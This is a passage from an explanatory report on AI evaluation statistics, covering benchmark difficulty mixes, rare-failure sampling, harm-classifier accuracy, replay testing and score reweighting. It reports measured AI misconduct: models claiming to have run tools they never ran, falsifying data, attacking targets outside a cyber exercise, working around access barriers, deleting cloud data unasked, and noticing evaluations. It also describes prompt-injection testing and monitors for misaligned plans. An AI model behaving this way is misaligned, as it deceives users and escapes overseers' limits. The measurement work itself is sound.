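A program that searches for reversals will find some by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets using some models and measured the correlations on others. The reversals remained but were weaker when the two groups of models had different architectures. Random subsets kept the positive correlation.

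These results show that reversals are possible on large groups of cases, but not that a particular user will encounter one. A hospital would see a reversal only if it received mainly patients in the reversed subset. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, makes a stronger claim in MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75 percent of new data. A negative correlation means that models that are better on average tend to do worse on those cases, but the top model doesn't necessarily come last.

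Vision-language models that were not trained specifically on these tasks also showed no reversals. Their correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because such models may have seen all of the data in training, or none of it.

Difficulty alone does not explain the reversals. Among the images that models most often got wrong, the correlation was close to zero and seldom negative. The researchers attribute the reversals to misleading cues, such as a marking on one hospital's X-rays that happens to go with a disease there. A model that relies on the cue does well at that hospital and badly where the cue is missing. Two X-rays can have the same average failure rate even though different models get them right, so an evaluator who grouped X-rays only by difficulty could miss the reversal.

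## Safety tests, harm classifiers and rare failures

If a model fails in 1 conversation out of 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of containing no failures, yet a service with 10 million conversations a day would see about 1,000 failures daily. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, calculate that for a rarer failure, with a true rate of 0.003%, an evaluator needs 100,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

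Safety testers select conversations that are likely to go wrong because a random sample may contain too few failures to study. Suppose 1% of a service's conversations are difficult, and a model fails in 1% of those and never in the rest. A random sample of 1,000 conversations contains 0.1 failures on average, while 1,000 difficult ones contain 10, which is enough to study. But the failure rate on the difficult test is 100 times the rate in use, and converting one into the other requires knowing what share of the traffic is difficult.

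### Tests built from difficult conversations

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it reported that recent models did almost perfectly on its standard set of requests for disallowed content, so the set no longer showed small changes in safety. OpenAI replaced it with a test of this kind, Production Benchmarks, which uses challenging examples from real conversations. OpenAI attached the same caution about average traffic to its GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 results, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies a similar one to tests for users under 18.

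OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports deception rates both in real traffic and on difficult tests. OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, for example by claiming to have run a tool it never ran. To measure the rate in traffic, the company gave some users GPT-5.2 Thinking before its general release and ran automated monitors over large samples of their conversations.

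| Where OpenAI measured deception | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts like those that had led to deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Coding tasks designed to be impossible | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Questions about a missing image, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |

GPT-5.2 was deceptive in 1.6% of traffic, about a fifth of GPT-5.1's rate, but it did worse than GPT-5.1 on two of the difficult tests. On the test with missing images, its rate was 88.8%. OpenAI found that this came partly from prompts with instructions such as "Only output an integer", which the model followed even when it had no image to read. When the format was lenient, the rate fell to 54%. Few ordinary users are likely to create this situation, so it hardly affects the rate in traffic. But the 88.8% is more relevant to a company whose software demands a bare number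 and sometimes fails to attach the image.

The difficult tests support the conclusions that the failure exists and that GPT-5.1 handles missing images better than GPT-5.2. They do not show that GPT-5.1 is less deceptive in general, and the traffic figures suggest that it is more deceptive.

OpenAI converts one difficult test into an estimate for ordinary use. It checks for harmful stereotypes with more than 600 prompts, chosen to be ten times as difficult as normal traffic, and divides the result by ten. The figures it reports, about 0.010 for GPT-5.2 and 0.013 for GPT-5.1, therefore correspond to about 0.10 and 0.13 on the test. The deception results cast doubt on whether one divisor suits every model. The deception rate on prompts that had led to deception before was 1.5 times the rate in traffic for GPT-5.1 and 3.4 times for GPT-5.2.

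A specially written test can also be easier than real use. On cybersecurity requests, GPT-5.2 complied with OpenAI's policy 99.3% of the time on synthetic data and 96.6% on production traffic, so it failed about five times as often on the real requests.

### Factual errors in use and on hard questions

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and used another model with web access to check the answers. When GPT-5.2 could browse the web, its hallucination rate was below 1% in each of five areas, including law, tax and current news.

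An error rate also depends on whether it counts claims or responses. AIgazine, a news site, reports that overall, 0.8% of GPT-5.2's claims contained an error and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The second figure is larger because a response usually contains several claims. If each of ten claims has an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 7.7%.

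AA-Omniscience, a test by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, uses difficult factual questions and lets models decline to answer. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. This means that when the model did not answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time instead of declining.

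The results for Claude Fable 5.1 show how much the denominator matters. Artificial Analysis reports that it answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It was therefore wrong on 22% and declined to answer 10%. The same results give three error rates:

| Denominator | Share wrong |
|---|---|
| All questions | 22% |
| Questions that the model attempted | 24% |
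| Questions that it did not answer correctly | 69% |

A model can guess often on AA-Omniscience and still make few errors in ordinary use. If it can correctly answer 98% of what its users ask and guesses on 59% of the rest, 1.2% of its answers will be wrong. This calculation assumes that the model guesses as readily on ordinary questions as on the test's hard ones, and the test results cannot confirm that.

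The denominator of the hallucination rate also changes from model to model, because it counts only the questions that the model doesn't answer correctly. Suppose one model answers 40% of the questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 40% of the rest, while a second answers 80% correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest. The second has the higher hallucination rate but is wrong on 12% of all questions, compared with 24% for the first. Its remaining questions are probably harder too, so the two rates describe behaviour on different difficulty mixes.

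Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's figure for the model was 4.2% and that the company changed it to 2% on launch day. OpenAI stated in a disclaimer on its announcement that its scores were the maximum at any effort setting. A published rate can therefore depend on the test conditions as well as on the choice of questions and the denominator.

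OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in normal use and uses them only to compare models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the comparison may favour Astra somewhat because the conversations were chosen from those where earlier models had failed.

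### When a classifier flags a message

A harm classifier is a program that flags messages likely to be harmful, so that a person can review them or the service can block them. Sensitivity, specificity, prevalence and positive predictive value apply to it just as they do to a medical test, with harmful messages in place of people who have the disease and harmless messages in place of people who don't.

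Suppose a developer tests a classifier on a set in which half the messages are harmful and finds a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. In deployment, one message in 1,000 is harmful. The harmful messages may also be subtler than those in the test, and the harmless ones more confusing, so that sensitivity falls to 60% and specificity to 97%. The table gives the results per 100,000 messages.

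| | Harmful | Harmful and flagged | Harmless but flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 50,000 | 47,500 | 500 | 99.0% |
| Use, same kinds of message | 100 | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| Use, harder messages | 100 | 60 | 2,997 | 2.0% |

The second row changes only the prevalence. The classifier is as accurate as before on each kind of message, but there are now 999 harmless messages for every harmful one, so a 1% error rate on harmless messages produces about ten times as many false flags as true ones. The third row adds the spectrum effect. The share of flags that are correct falls from 8.7% to 2.0%, and the classifier misses 40 of the 100 harmful messages instead of 5.

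Using odds separates the effects of prevalence and spectrum. On the test set, the odds that a flag is right are 95 to 1. The change in prevalence divides those odds by 999. The change in spectrum divides them by another 4.75, because the likelihood ratio of a flag falls from 95 (95% divided by 1%) to 20 (60% divided by 3%). These factors are the same whichever change comes first, unlike the percentage points in Model A's gap.

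A change in prevalence makes a flag less reliable by far more than a change in difficulty mix does, but it doesn't change the share of harmful messages that the classifier misses. A developer who adjusted only for prevalence would plan for 1,094 flags and 5 missed messages per 100,000, but would actually have 3,057 flags to review and eight times as many missed messages.

Harmless messages that look harmful reduce the share of correct flags more than subtle harmful messages do. If only sensitivity fell, to 60%, 5.7% of flags would be correct, compared with 3.1% if only specificity fell, to 97%.

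These drops are plausible if the test set resembles a medical study that compares severe cases with healthy controls, with blatant threats on one side and recipe requests on the other. Real traffic includes novelists writing about murder, nurses asking about overdoses, and people whose intent is hard to see. OpenAI's tests on self-harm and violence contain conversations in which the danger can be clear from the whole exchange but typically not from any single message.

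The spectrum effect can also make a classifier look worse in testing than it is in deployment. If the developer tested the classifier only on borderline messages, it would probably do better on ordinary traffic, where most harmless messages are not borderline. If its sensitivity there were 95% and its specificity 99.9%, about 49% of its flags would be correct at the same prevalence of one in 1,000.

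Developers who review only flagged messages can measure positive predictive value in use (the share of flags that are right), but they learn very little about sensitivity because they don't see the harmful messages that the classifier missed. In the third row, 40 of the 96,943 unflagged messages are harmful, so reviewers would have to read about 2,400 unflagged messages to find one.

Developers can catch more harm by flagging messages on weaker evidence, but this also flags more harmless messages. OpenAI reports that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. It acknowledges that the safeguards can inconvenience harmless users, and it lets users retry a blocked request on a less capable model. The tenfold increase does not show how sensitivity changed, since some of the blocked activity may have been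 harmless.

In the rarest category, every flag in real use may be wrong. OpenAI monitors its models for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go against what users or developers intend, and grades each case from 0 to 4. Grade 4 is for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. According to OpenAI, the monitor has assigned this grade only by mistake or in artificial tests of the monitor. Those tests can show that it recognises the planted examples, but not how often real ones occur.

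### Replaying real conversations

A developer can estimate a new model's failure rate before release by testing it on a representative sample of past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a way to do this and tests it on four releases of GPT-5-series models. The researchers keep the earlier part of each conversation, have the new model write the next response, and use a classifier to look for failures. Because the conversations come from real use, the sample has roughly the same mix of easy and hard cases as that use.

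OpenAI applied the method to 54,218 programming tasks that its staff had given to Codex. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 or above, a rate of 0.063%, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, or 0.135%. Grade 3 covers actions such as deleting cloud data without asking. If failures occur independently, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.04% to 0.09% for Astra and about 0.11% to 0.17% for Sol, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

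The flag counts are uncertain because even a tiny false positive rate matters with this many tasks. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.03% of tasks, about 16 of each model's flags would be false. The true counts would then be 18 and 57, and Astra's improvement would be 68% instead of 53%. This error affects the comparison between the models less than it affects either model's rate.

Difficult tests ranked the models in the same order but gave very different rates. In simulated workplace tasks, OpenAI recorded how often the models tried to get around a barrier such as an access error. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these cases were low-stakes, so they are not directly comparable with grade 3 flags, but using 19% as Astra's rate of serious misbehaviour in staff use would overstate it by a factor of about 300.

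The replay has weaknesses. Another model simulated the tool responses, and a judge shown a real and a replayed conversation picked Astra's replay as the real one 42.6% of the time. A perfect imitation would have scored 50%. Astra's reasoning also mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, and a model may behave differently when its reasoning treats a task as a possible test. OpenAI warns that its staff's tasks differ from those of outside users, so the target mix for the public product may also differ.

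Outside researchers seldom have access to a company's conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll, both at OpenAI, tried the method with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. They compared the predictions for five models and 19 kinds of failure with OpenAI's estimates of failure rates in actual use. For the three models in their main comparison, the predictions were off by a factor of about three on average.

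An error of that size is tolerable when the rates vary by a factor of 10,000, because the predictions still separate common failures from rare ones. But single predictions can be much further off. The researchers found that 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so if the predicted rate is 0.1%, the real rate could be anywhere from roughly 0.01% to 1%.

The method did much worse on failures involving tools and longer tasks, such as lying about completed work. Errors for six such categories were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat has few such conversations, and about two-thirds of the sample had at most two user messages. Collecting more short chats would not fill this coverage gap.

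### What zero failures can show

When a test finds no failures, the number of attempts determines how low a failure rate an evaluator can claim. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After 500 attempts without a failure, an evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.6%. A service with a million similar conversations a day could still have nearly 6,000 failures among them.

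The safety company Apollo Research found a rare failure in GPT-6 Astra by running a simulated research task 10,000 times. Astra falsified data in 17 of those runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsified data.

The limit of 3/n applies only to cases like those in the test, and small changes in a case can greatly change the failure rate. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra into simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The failure rate in use would therefore depend heavily on how clearly people write their instructions.

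A difficult test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit also holds in ordinary use if failures are no more likely there than on the test. The evaluator must be able to defend that assumption, which is weakest for situations that nobody thought to include in the test. OpenAI planted two tempting but forbidden targets in a set of very hard hacking tasks, and the model, Astra, attacked neither. OpenAI cautions that this is limited evidence about other tasks and doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings.

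Apollo does not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because the model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest effort setting.

### Opponents who look for the hardest case

Anyone who estimates how often a system will fail in use assumes that people aren't trying to make it fail. An attacker tries different requests until one works, so the average failure rate over any fixed mix of requests is a poor guide to whether the attack will eventually succeed.

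One common attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks in OpenAI's internal test. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, used 1,810 attacks selected from its own competitions and allowed up to 15 attempts in each scenario. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one attempt would succeed against Astra with its safeguards, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

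Astra is clearly the harder of the two to attack with these methods, but the 8.5% does not measure what a more persistent attacker could achieve. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.6%, and at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 45% of the time. It might instead be that attacks always succeed in 8.5% of the scenarios and never in the rest. Repeated attempts at one scenario would then not help, but an attacker who kept switching scenarios would need to try about 12 on average to find one where the attack works.

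Tests also use attacks that the testers already know. OpenAI acknowledged that its prompt injection tests for GPT-5.2 overstate robustness for this reason. The test attacks came from the same data OpenAI had used in training. Such a test has no items for new attacks, so reweighting its results cannot account for them.

Attackers can also change the target mix once they find a weakness. Suppose 1 in 1,000 harmful requests uses an unusual phrasing, and a classifier catches only 20% of those but 99% of the rest. Its overall sensitivity is 98.9%. If the phrasing spreads until every harmful request uses it, sensitivity drops to 20%, but a retest on the old mix would still give 98.9%.

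## Correcting a score for a different mix

An evaluator who knows a system's accuracy at each level of difficulty can estimate its accuracy on a different mix of tasks by averaging those accuracies, weighted by each level's share of the new mix. Statisticians call this method post-stratification. Pollsters use it when their sample contains too many older people, weighting each age group's answers by the group's share of the population. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues used it to recover accuracy on the original image collections, but an evaluator outside the laboratory also has to estimate the target mix and the error in the result.

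### The procedure

1. Choose a measure of difficulty that applies to both benchmark items and real tasks, such as the time a skilled person needs.
2. Divide the benchmark items into strata. Very wide strata mix items that differ a lot in difficulty, while very narrow ones contain too few items.
3. Measure the system's accuracy in each stratum.
4. Draw a random sample of real tasks and grade their difficulty in the same way. Nobody needs to know the correct answers to these tasks, because this step only estimates the target mix.
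5. Multiply each stratum's accuracy by its share of the target mix and add the results.
6. Calculate the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, and attach an interval.

With vₖ for the target share of stratum k, aₖ for the accuracy in it and nₖ for its number of items, the standard error is

√(Σ vₖ² aₖ(1 − aₖ)/nₖ).

This formula covers one attempt per item and treats the target mix as known.

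### Model A's corrected score

Suppose Model A gets 392 of 400 easy benchmark items right (98%) and 40 of 100 hard ones (40%). The company's tasks are 40% easy and 60% hard, so the model's estimated accuracy on them is 0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 40% = 63.2%.

| Stratum | Items | Accuracy | Standard error | Share of benchmark | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 400 | 98% | 0.7 points | 80% | 40% |
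| Hard | 100 | 40% | 4.9 points | 20% | 60% |

The original score of 86.4% has a standard error of 1.1 points and a 95% confidence interval from 84.2% to 88.6%. The corrected score has a standard error of 3.0 points and an interval from 57.4% to 69.0%. The corrected score is less precise because the hard stratum has most of the weight but only a fifth of the items. That stratum contributes 99% of the corrected score's variance (the square of the standard error).

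More hard items would restore the precision, as long as accuracy on them stayed at 40%.

| Hard items | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | ±5.8 |
| 200 | 2.1 points | ±4.1 |
| 400 | 1.5 points | ±2.9 |
| 723 | 1.1 points | ±2.2 |

The company would therefore need 623 more hard items to match the precision of the original score. Adding 400 easy items instead would reduce the standard error by less than 0.01 points. The company could even discard 333 of its existing easy items, leaving 67 easy and 100 hard, and the standard error would still be close to 3.0.

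Sun and colleagues give a simple procedure for cutting a benchmark down to a target mix in this way. To keep 100 items, an evaluator divides the target mix into 100 equal parts, from easiest to hardest, and notes the difficulty at the middle of each part. For each of these difficulties in turn, the evaluator keeps the unused item closest to it. The shorter test needs no weights, and evaluating each later model takes less compute.

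*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) keeps only one question per stratum. It estimates difficulty from earlier runs, sorts the questions into strata of roughly equal size, and selects the question closest to each stratum's median difficulty. It then weights each question by its stratum's share of the benchmark. An evaluator could use the target shares instead, but couldn't measure how much accuracy varies within a stratum from a single question.

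The target mix is also an estimate. If the company graded 200 real tasks and found 80 easy ones, the share of easy tasks has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Because Model A's two accuracies are 58 points apart, this contributes a standard error of about 2.0 points to the accuracy estimate. Combining the two sources of error gives a standard error of 3.6 points and an interval from about 56% to 70%. Grading 1,000 tasks would reduce the combined standard error to 3.1 points.

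### More precision from the same effort

A company that has not yet built its test can design it for the target mix. With 500 items, the best split for Model A is 80 easy and 420 hard, which gives a standard error of 1.6 points instead of 3.0. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) studied such designs on image datasets in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*. They grouped images by a model's predicted performance on them, then sampled from each group. This consistently gave more precise accuracy estimates than a simple random sample, with efficiency gains of up to ten times.

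Automated marking can help when there are plenty of hard items but checking the answers is expensive. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called LACE, in which experts mark a random subset of the answers and a cheap signal, such as another model's judgement, is available for every item.

Suppose experts mark Model A's answers to 100 of 1,000 hard items and find 40% correct. The automated judge passes 50% of those answers but only 46% of all 1,000. The marked items were apparently a little easier than the rest, so LACE lowers the estimate. If the expert marks typically change by 0.7 points for each point of change in the judge's, the 4-point gap lowers the estimate by 2.8 points, to 37.2%. A judge that is equally lenient on all the items doesn't distort the estimate, because the calculation uses only the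 difference between its two pass rates.

The gain in efficiency is 1/(1 − (1 − π)R²), where π is the share of items that experts mark and R² is the share of the variation in correctness that the cheap signals explain within a stratum. With π at 0.1 and R² at 0.5, the gain is 1.8, and the standard error of Model A's corrected score would fall from 3.0 to 2.2 points. The LACE paper reports relative efficiencies from 2.73 to 11.03 in tests of within-stratum accuracy on eight benchmarks. For scores weighted by a deployment mix, it gives a formula and theory but no experiment.

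### Accuracy on these items and on others like them

The right interval depends on whether a claim is about the benchmark's own questions or the wider population they came from. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) develops separate estimates for benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy.

Suppose Model A always solves the same 40 of a benchmark's 100 hard items and always fails the other 60. Every run gives 40%, so its benchmark accuracy on hard items is certain. But a fresh set of 100 hard items might contain 35 or 45 that it can solve, so its generalized accuracy still has a standard error of 4.9 points. Repeated runs can't reduce that error. If Model A instead had a 40% chance on every hard item, ten attempts at each would reduce the standard error of both benchmark and generalized accuracy to 1.5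 points.

A company's tasks differ from the benchmark's items, so a corrected score needs generalized accuracy in each stratum. The standard errors calculated above are for generalized accuracy. NIST points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer then has no firm evidence that one would do better on new questions.

Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which are closely related to item response theory and treat the questions as random draws from a larger population. They tested this approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond. For generalized accuracy, its estimates were similar to those from plain averaging, but its intervals were narrower. However, it requires additional assumptions about the data, some of which the evaluator can check.

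Generalized accuracy still assumes the benchmark's difficulty mix, but an evaluator could instead average a fitted model's predicted chances of success over the target mix. This would help when a stratum has few items, because results at neighbouring difficulties inform the estimate. But the estimate would then depend on whether the assumed shape of the accuracy curve is right.

### A correction for prompts that dropped out

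*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (Truong, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used post-stratification to keep the difficulty mix constant while testing whether writing style affects language models' accuracy. Two models rewrote benchmark prompts in the styles of 1,200 invented people, such as an elderly person from a small town. A check then removed any rewrite that had lost information needed for the answer.

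Hard prompts could be more likely to fail this check, which would make the remaining set easier. One of the rewriting models, Gemma-3-27b-it, also refused to rewrite 21% of the prompts in CosmosQA, a test of common sense, and 10% of those in DS-1000, a test of data science programming.

To correct for this, the researchers sorted the original prompts into ten strata by ten models' average performance on each prompt. They measured performance on the surviving prompts in each stratum, then averaged the results, weighting each stratum by its share of the original benchmark.

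Suppose a model answers 90% of easy prompts and 50% of hard ones correctly. If the original benchmark has equal numbers of each, the model's score is 70%. If the check removes 10% of the easy prompts and 40% of the hard ones, 60% of the remaining prompts are easy and the score rises to 74%. A writing style that lowered the model's accuracy by 4 points would then appear to have no effect. Reweighting to equal shares brings the 74% back to 70% and makes the effect visible.

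Truong and colleagues had an easier problem than a company does, because their target mix was the original benchmark. They knew that mix exactly, and the surviving prompts came from the same benchmark. Their work supports using reweighting to make comparisons within an experiment fair, but it does not test whether reweighting predicts accuracy in deployment.

### No weight can repair an empty stratum

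Suppose 10% of the company's tasks are very hard, 50% are hard and 40% are easy, but the benchmark has no very hard items. The easy and hard tasks contribute 0.4 × 98 + 0.5 × 40 = 59.2 points to Model A's overall accuracy. The very hard tasks could add anything from 0 to 10 points, so we can only tell from the benchmark that overall accuracy is between 59.2% and 69.2%. If Model A does no better on very hard tasks than on hard ones, the upper limit falls to 63.2%.

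An evaluator might leave out the empty stratum and rescale the other weights to add up to 100%. This gives 65.8%, which is above that upper limit. The rescaled score is correct only if the model does as well on the very hard tasks as it does on average on the others. LACE's formula for deployment scores can't be used here, because it requires the benchmark to cover every kind of task in the target mix.

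Coverage gaps also make progress harder to detect. Sun and colleagues consider a new version of a model that is better by at least a certain amount across one continuous range of difficulty, whose location is unknown. If the range is no wider than the benchmark's largest gap, the whole improvement may lie inside the gap, leaving the results on every item unchanged. They prove that a statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate then cannot guarantee more than a 5% chance of detecting the improvement, however often the evaluator repeats the benchmark. If the range is wider than the largest gap, it must contain at least one item, and the chance of detection approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows.

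The proof uses a test that compares the two versions item by item, which can require a very large number of attempts. For AMC23, which has 40 items, the test needs more than 400 attempts per item by each version to guarantee a 95% chance of detecting a 30-point improvement. The theorem also describes the worst case, whereas a real improvement will often extend a little beyond the gap and raise the results on nearby items.

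### Filling gaps with rewritten items

Sun and colleagues also developed BenchFill, a method that creates new items to fill gaps in a benchmark's range of difficulty. It targets the middle of the largest gap and starts with existing items of similar difficulty. A language model rewrites four of them at a time, producing four variants of each. Another model checks the answers, and the models used to calibrate the original benchmark then attempt the valid variants to place them on the same difficulty scale. The variants closest to the target go into the next round of rewriting, and the process runs for up to eight rounds. At least three human experts check the final item before it enters the benchmark.

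The researchers added three items to each of eight benchmarks and measured the combined width of the three largest gaps before and after.

| Method | Average reduction in the three largest gaps |
|---|---|
| Rewriting randomly chosen items | 17.52% |
| BenchFill | 32.67% |
| Items placed exactly in the middle of the largest gaps | 35.06% |

Even perfect placement gives only 35%, because once the widest gaps are cut in half, other gaps are among the three widest. BenchFill's items were on average 0.005 from their target difficulty on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.048 for random rewriting. The researchers also made longer versions of four mathematics tests, such as AMC23, which they expanded from 40 to 80 items.

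One new item can narrow a gap, but measuring accuracy in a stratum with a large weight takes far more. BenchFill also fills gaps only between a benchmark's easiest and hardest items. Sun and colleagues set the easiest item at 0 and the hardest at 1, so a benchmark might have no wide gaps on this scale even if all of a company's work is harder than the benchmark's hardest item. An evaluator can find that problem only by placing the company's tasks on the same scale.

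### Why a corrected score can still be wrong

The confidence interval covers only chance errors. In the earlier example, Model A's field accuracy was 56.4%, because it did worse on the company's tasks than on benchmark items of the same difficulty. If the benchmark had 723 hard items, the corrected score would be 63.2%, with an interval from about 61% to 65%. The extra items would make the estimate more precise but leave it 6.8 points too high.

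These remaining gaps arise when equally difficult tasks differ in other ways, such as writing style. After correcting for difficulty, Truong and colleagues still found large differences between the styles on which models did best and worst. Qwen-3-32b's accuracy fell from 78% in the best style to 73% in the worst on common-sense questions, and from 18% to 12% on programming tasks. Language models imitated these styles, so the size of the effect for real users is uncertain. But a benchmark in formal English may overestimate accuracy on customers' casual messages even if its difficulty mix is right.

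Wrong difficulty labels can undo much of the correction. Suppose someone mislabels 10% of the easy tasks as hard and 10% of the hard ones as easy, both on Model A's benchmark and in the company's sample. The benchmark items labelled hard then include 90 hard items and 40 easy ones, and the model gets 57.8% of them right. In the company's work, only 7% of the tasks labelled hard are really easy, compared with 31% on the benchmark. The corrected score is then 74.1%, so the mislabelling removes almost half of the 23.2-point correction.

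Real labels can be much worse than that. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found only a weak relationship between the question writers' difficulty labels and the questions' difficulty for the 22 language models. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, compared its difficulty estimates with a language model's scores and found a rank correlation of −0.40. A negative correlation is expected, since scores should fall as difficulty rises, but this one is only moderate.

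Labels based on models' results can be wrong for a new model. Sun and colleagues' estimates barely changed when they dropped any one of their 12 models (the correlation with the original estimates was at least 0.91). This is evidence that the labels suit models similar to those 12, but it is weaker evidence for a later model with different strengths, so an evaluator should check that the new model's accuracy still falls from one stratum to the next.

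A corrected score also becomes outdated when the target mix changes. If the share of hard tasks rises from 60% to 70%, Model A's expected accuracy falls from 63.2% to 57.4%. This is the easiest failure to fix, because an evaluator who has kept the accuracy of each stratum can update the weights with a new sample of tasks, without rerunning the benchmark.

### When nobody knows the target mix

A developer who releases a model to the public, or a company that has not started using one, may have no tasks to sample, but can still summarize its scores in several ways. The table shows three of these summaries for Model A and for Model B, which gets 90% of easy tasks and 60% of hard tasks right.

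| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for easy and hard | 69% | 75% |
| Range if 30% to 70% of tasks are easy | 57.4% to 80.6% | 69% to 81% |
| Worst stratum | 40% | 60% |

Sun and colleagues recommend equal weights as a neutral default, but the resulting 69% predicts Model A's field accuracy only for a user whose tasks are half easy and half hard. The score also depends on where the evaluator draws the line between easy and hard tasks.

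A range is more informative for a decision and can settle a choice even when it is wide. Model B is more accurate whenever fewer than about 71% of tasks are easy, so it is the better choice throughout the range above, even though Model A's accuracy could vary by 23 points across it. If the company needed 65% accuracy, Model B would qualify throughout the range, while Model A would qualify only if at least 43% of the tasks were easy. The evaluator still has to justify the limits of 30% and 70%.

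Accuracy in the worst stratum is a suitable score when failures on hard tasks have very serious consequences. No mix of the tested strata can have a lower accuracy, as long as accuracy in each stratum is the same on the real tasks. But chance makes this score too low when there are many small strata. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of ten strata of 50 items, the lowest of the ten results will typically be about 71%.

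Gans suggests demanding a safety margin. In his model, an organisation that relies on a benchmark that weights every gap in the AI's knowledge equally should adopt a system only if its benchmark error is below the tolerable error divided by 1 + CV². CV is the standard deviation of the gap sizes divided by their average, and it equals 1 when the known points are scattered at random. In that case, the benchmark error must be less than half of what the organisation can tolerate. Gans acknowledges that organisations cannot get CV from ordinary leaderboards, so he also argues for evaluations weighted by actual use.

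Once some real tasks exist, a small test on them avoids most of these assumptions. About 280 randomly chosen tasks with checked answers would measure Model A's field accuracy with a standard error of 3.0 points, the same as that of the corrected score from the 500-item benchmark. The result would include the effect of any difference in kind, so it would centre on 56.4% instead of 63.2%. With 100 tasks, the 95% margin would be about 10 points either way, which is narrow enough to reject the original score of 86.4% but too wide to distinguish 56.4% from 63.2%.

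Very small tests are unreliable for choosing between similar models. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) checked how often small selections of items ranked two models in the same order as the full benchmark. With 10 items from MMLU-Pro, every selection method agreed with the full benchmark less than 80% of the time when the models were 3.5 points apart. Distinguishing similar models often took 250 items, and at that size random selection did about as well as the more elaborate methods.

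The benchmark accuracies predict a larger gap between Models A and B, 8.8 points in the company's use. If the two models' successes are independent within each stratum, a trial on 25 random tasks would put Model B ahead roughly three times in four, and a trial on 100 tasks more than nine times in ten. If the company also grades the difficulty of those 100 tasks, it will have a first estimate of the target mix and can use the benchmark's accuracy curves to check whether the trial's result is plausible.

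## What an evaluation report should state about difficulty

A buyer can reweight a benchmark score only if the evaluator has published the number of items at each difficulty level and the system's accuracy on them, which a single percentage leaves out. Studies of diagnostic tests often left out similar information, and since 2003 many medical journals have asked researchers to follow a checklist that covers how they chose their patients and how ill those patients were.

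### What medical studies have to report

The checklist is STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy). *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) sets out a revised version with 30 items, which it presents as a minimum. Several items help readers judge whether a study's patients resemble their own, and these have rough counterparts in AI evaluation.

| What STARD 2015 requires | Counterpart in AI evaluation |
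|---|---|
| The test's intended use and clinical role | The work the system is meant to do |
| How researchers identified possible participants, such as by symptoms or earlier test results | Where the items came from and what filters they passed |
| Whether participants formed a consecutive, random or convenience series | Whether the items are a random sample of real tasks |
| Severity of disease in people who have it | Number of items at each level of difficulty |
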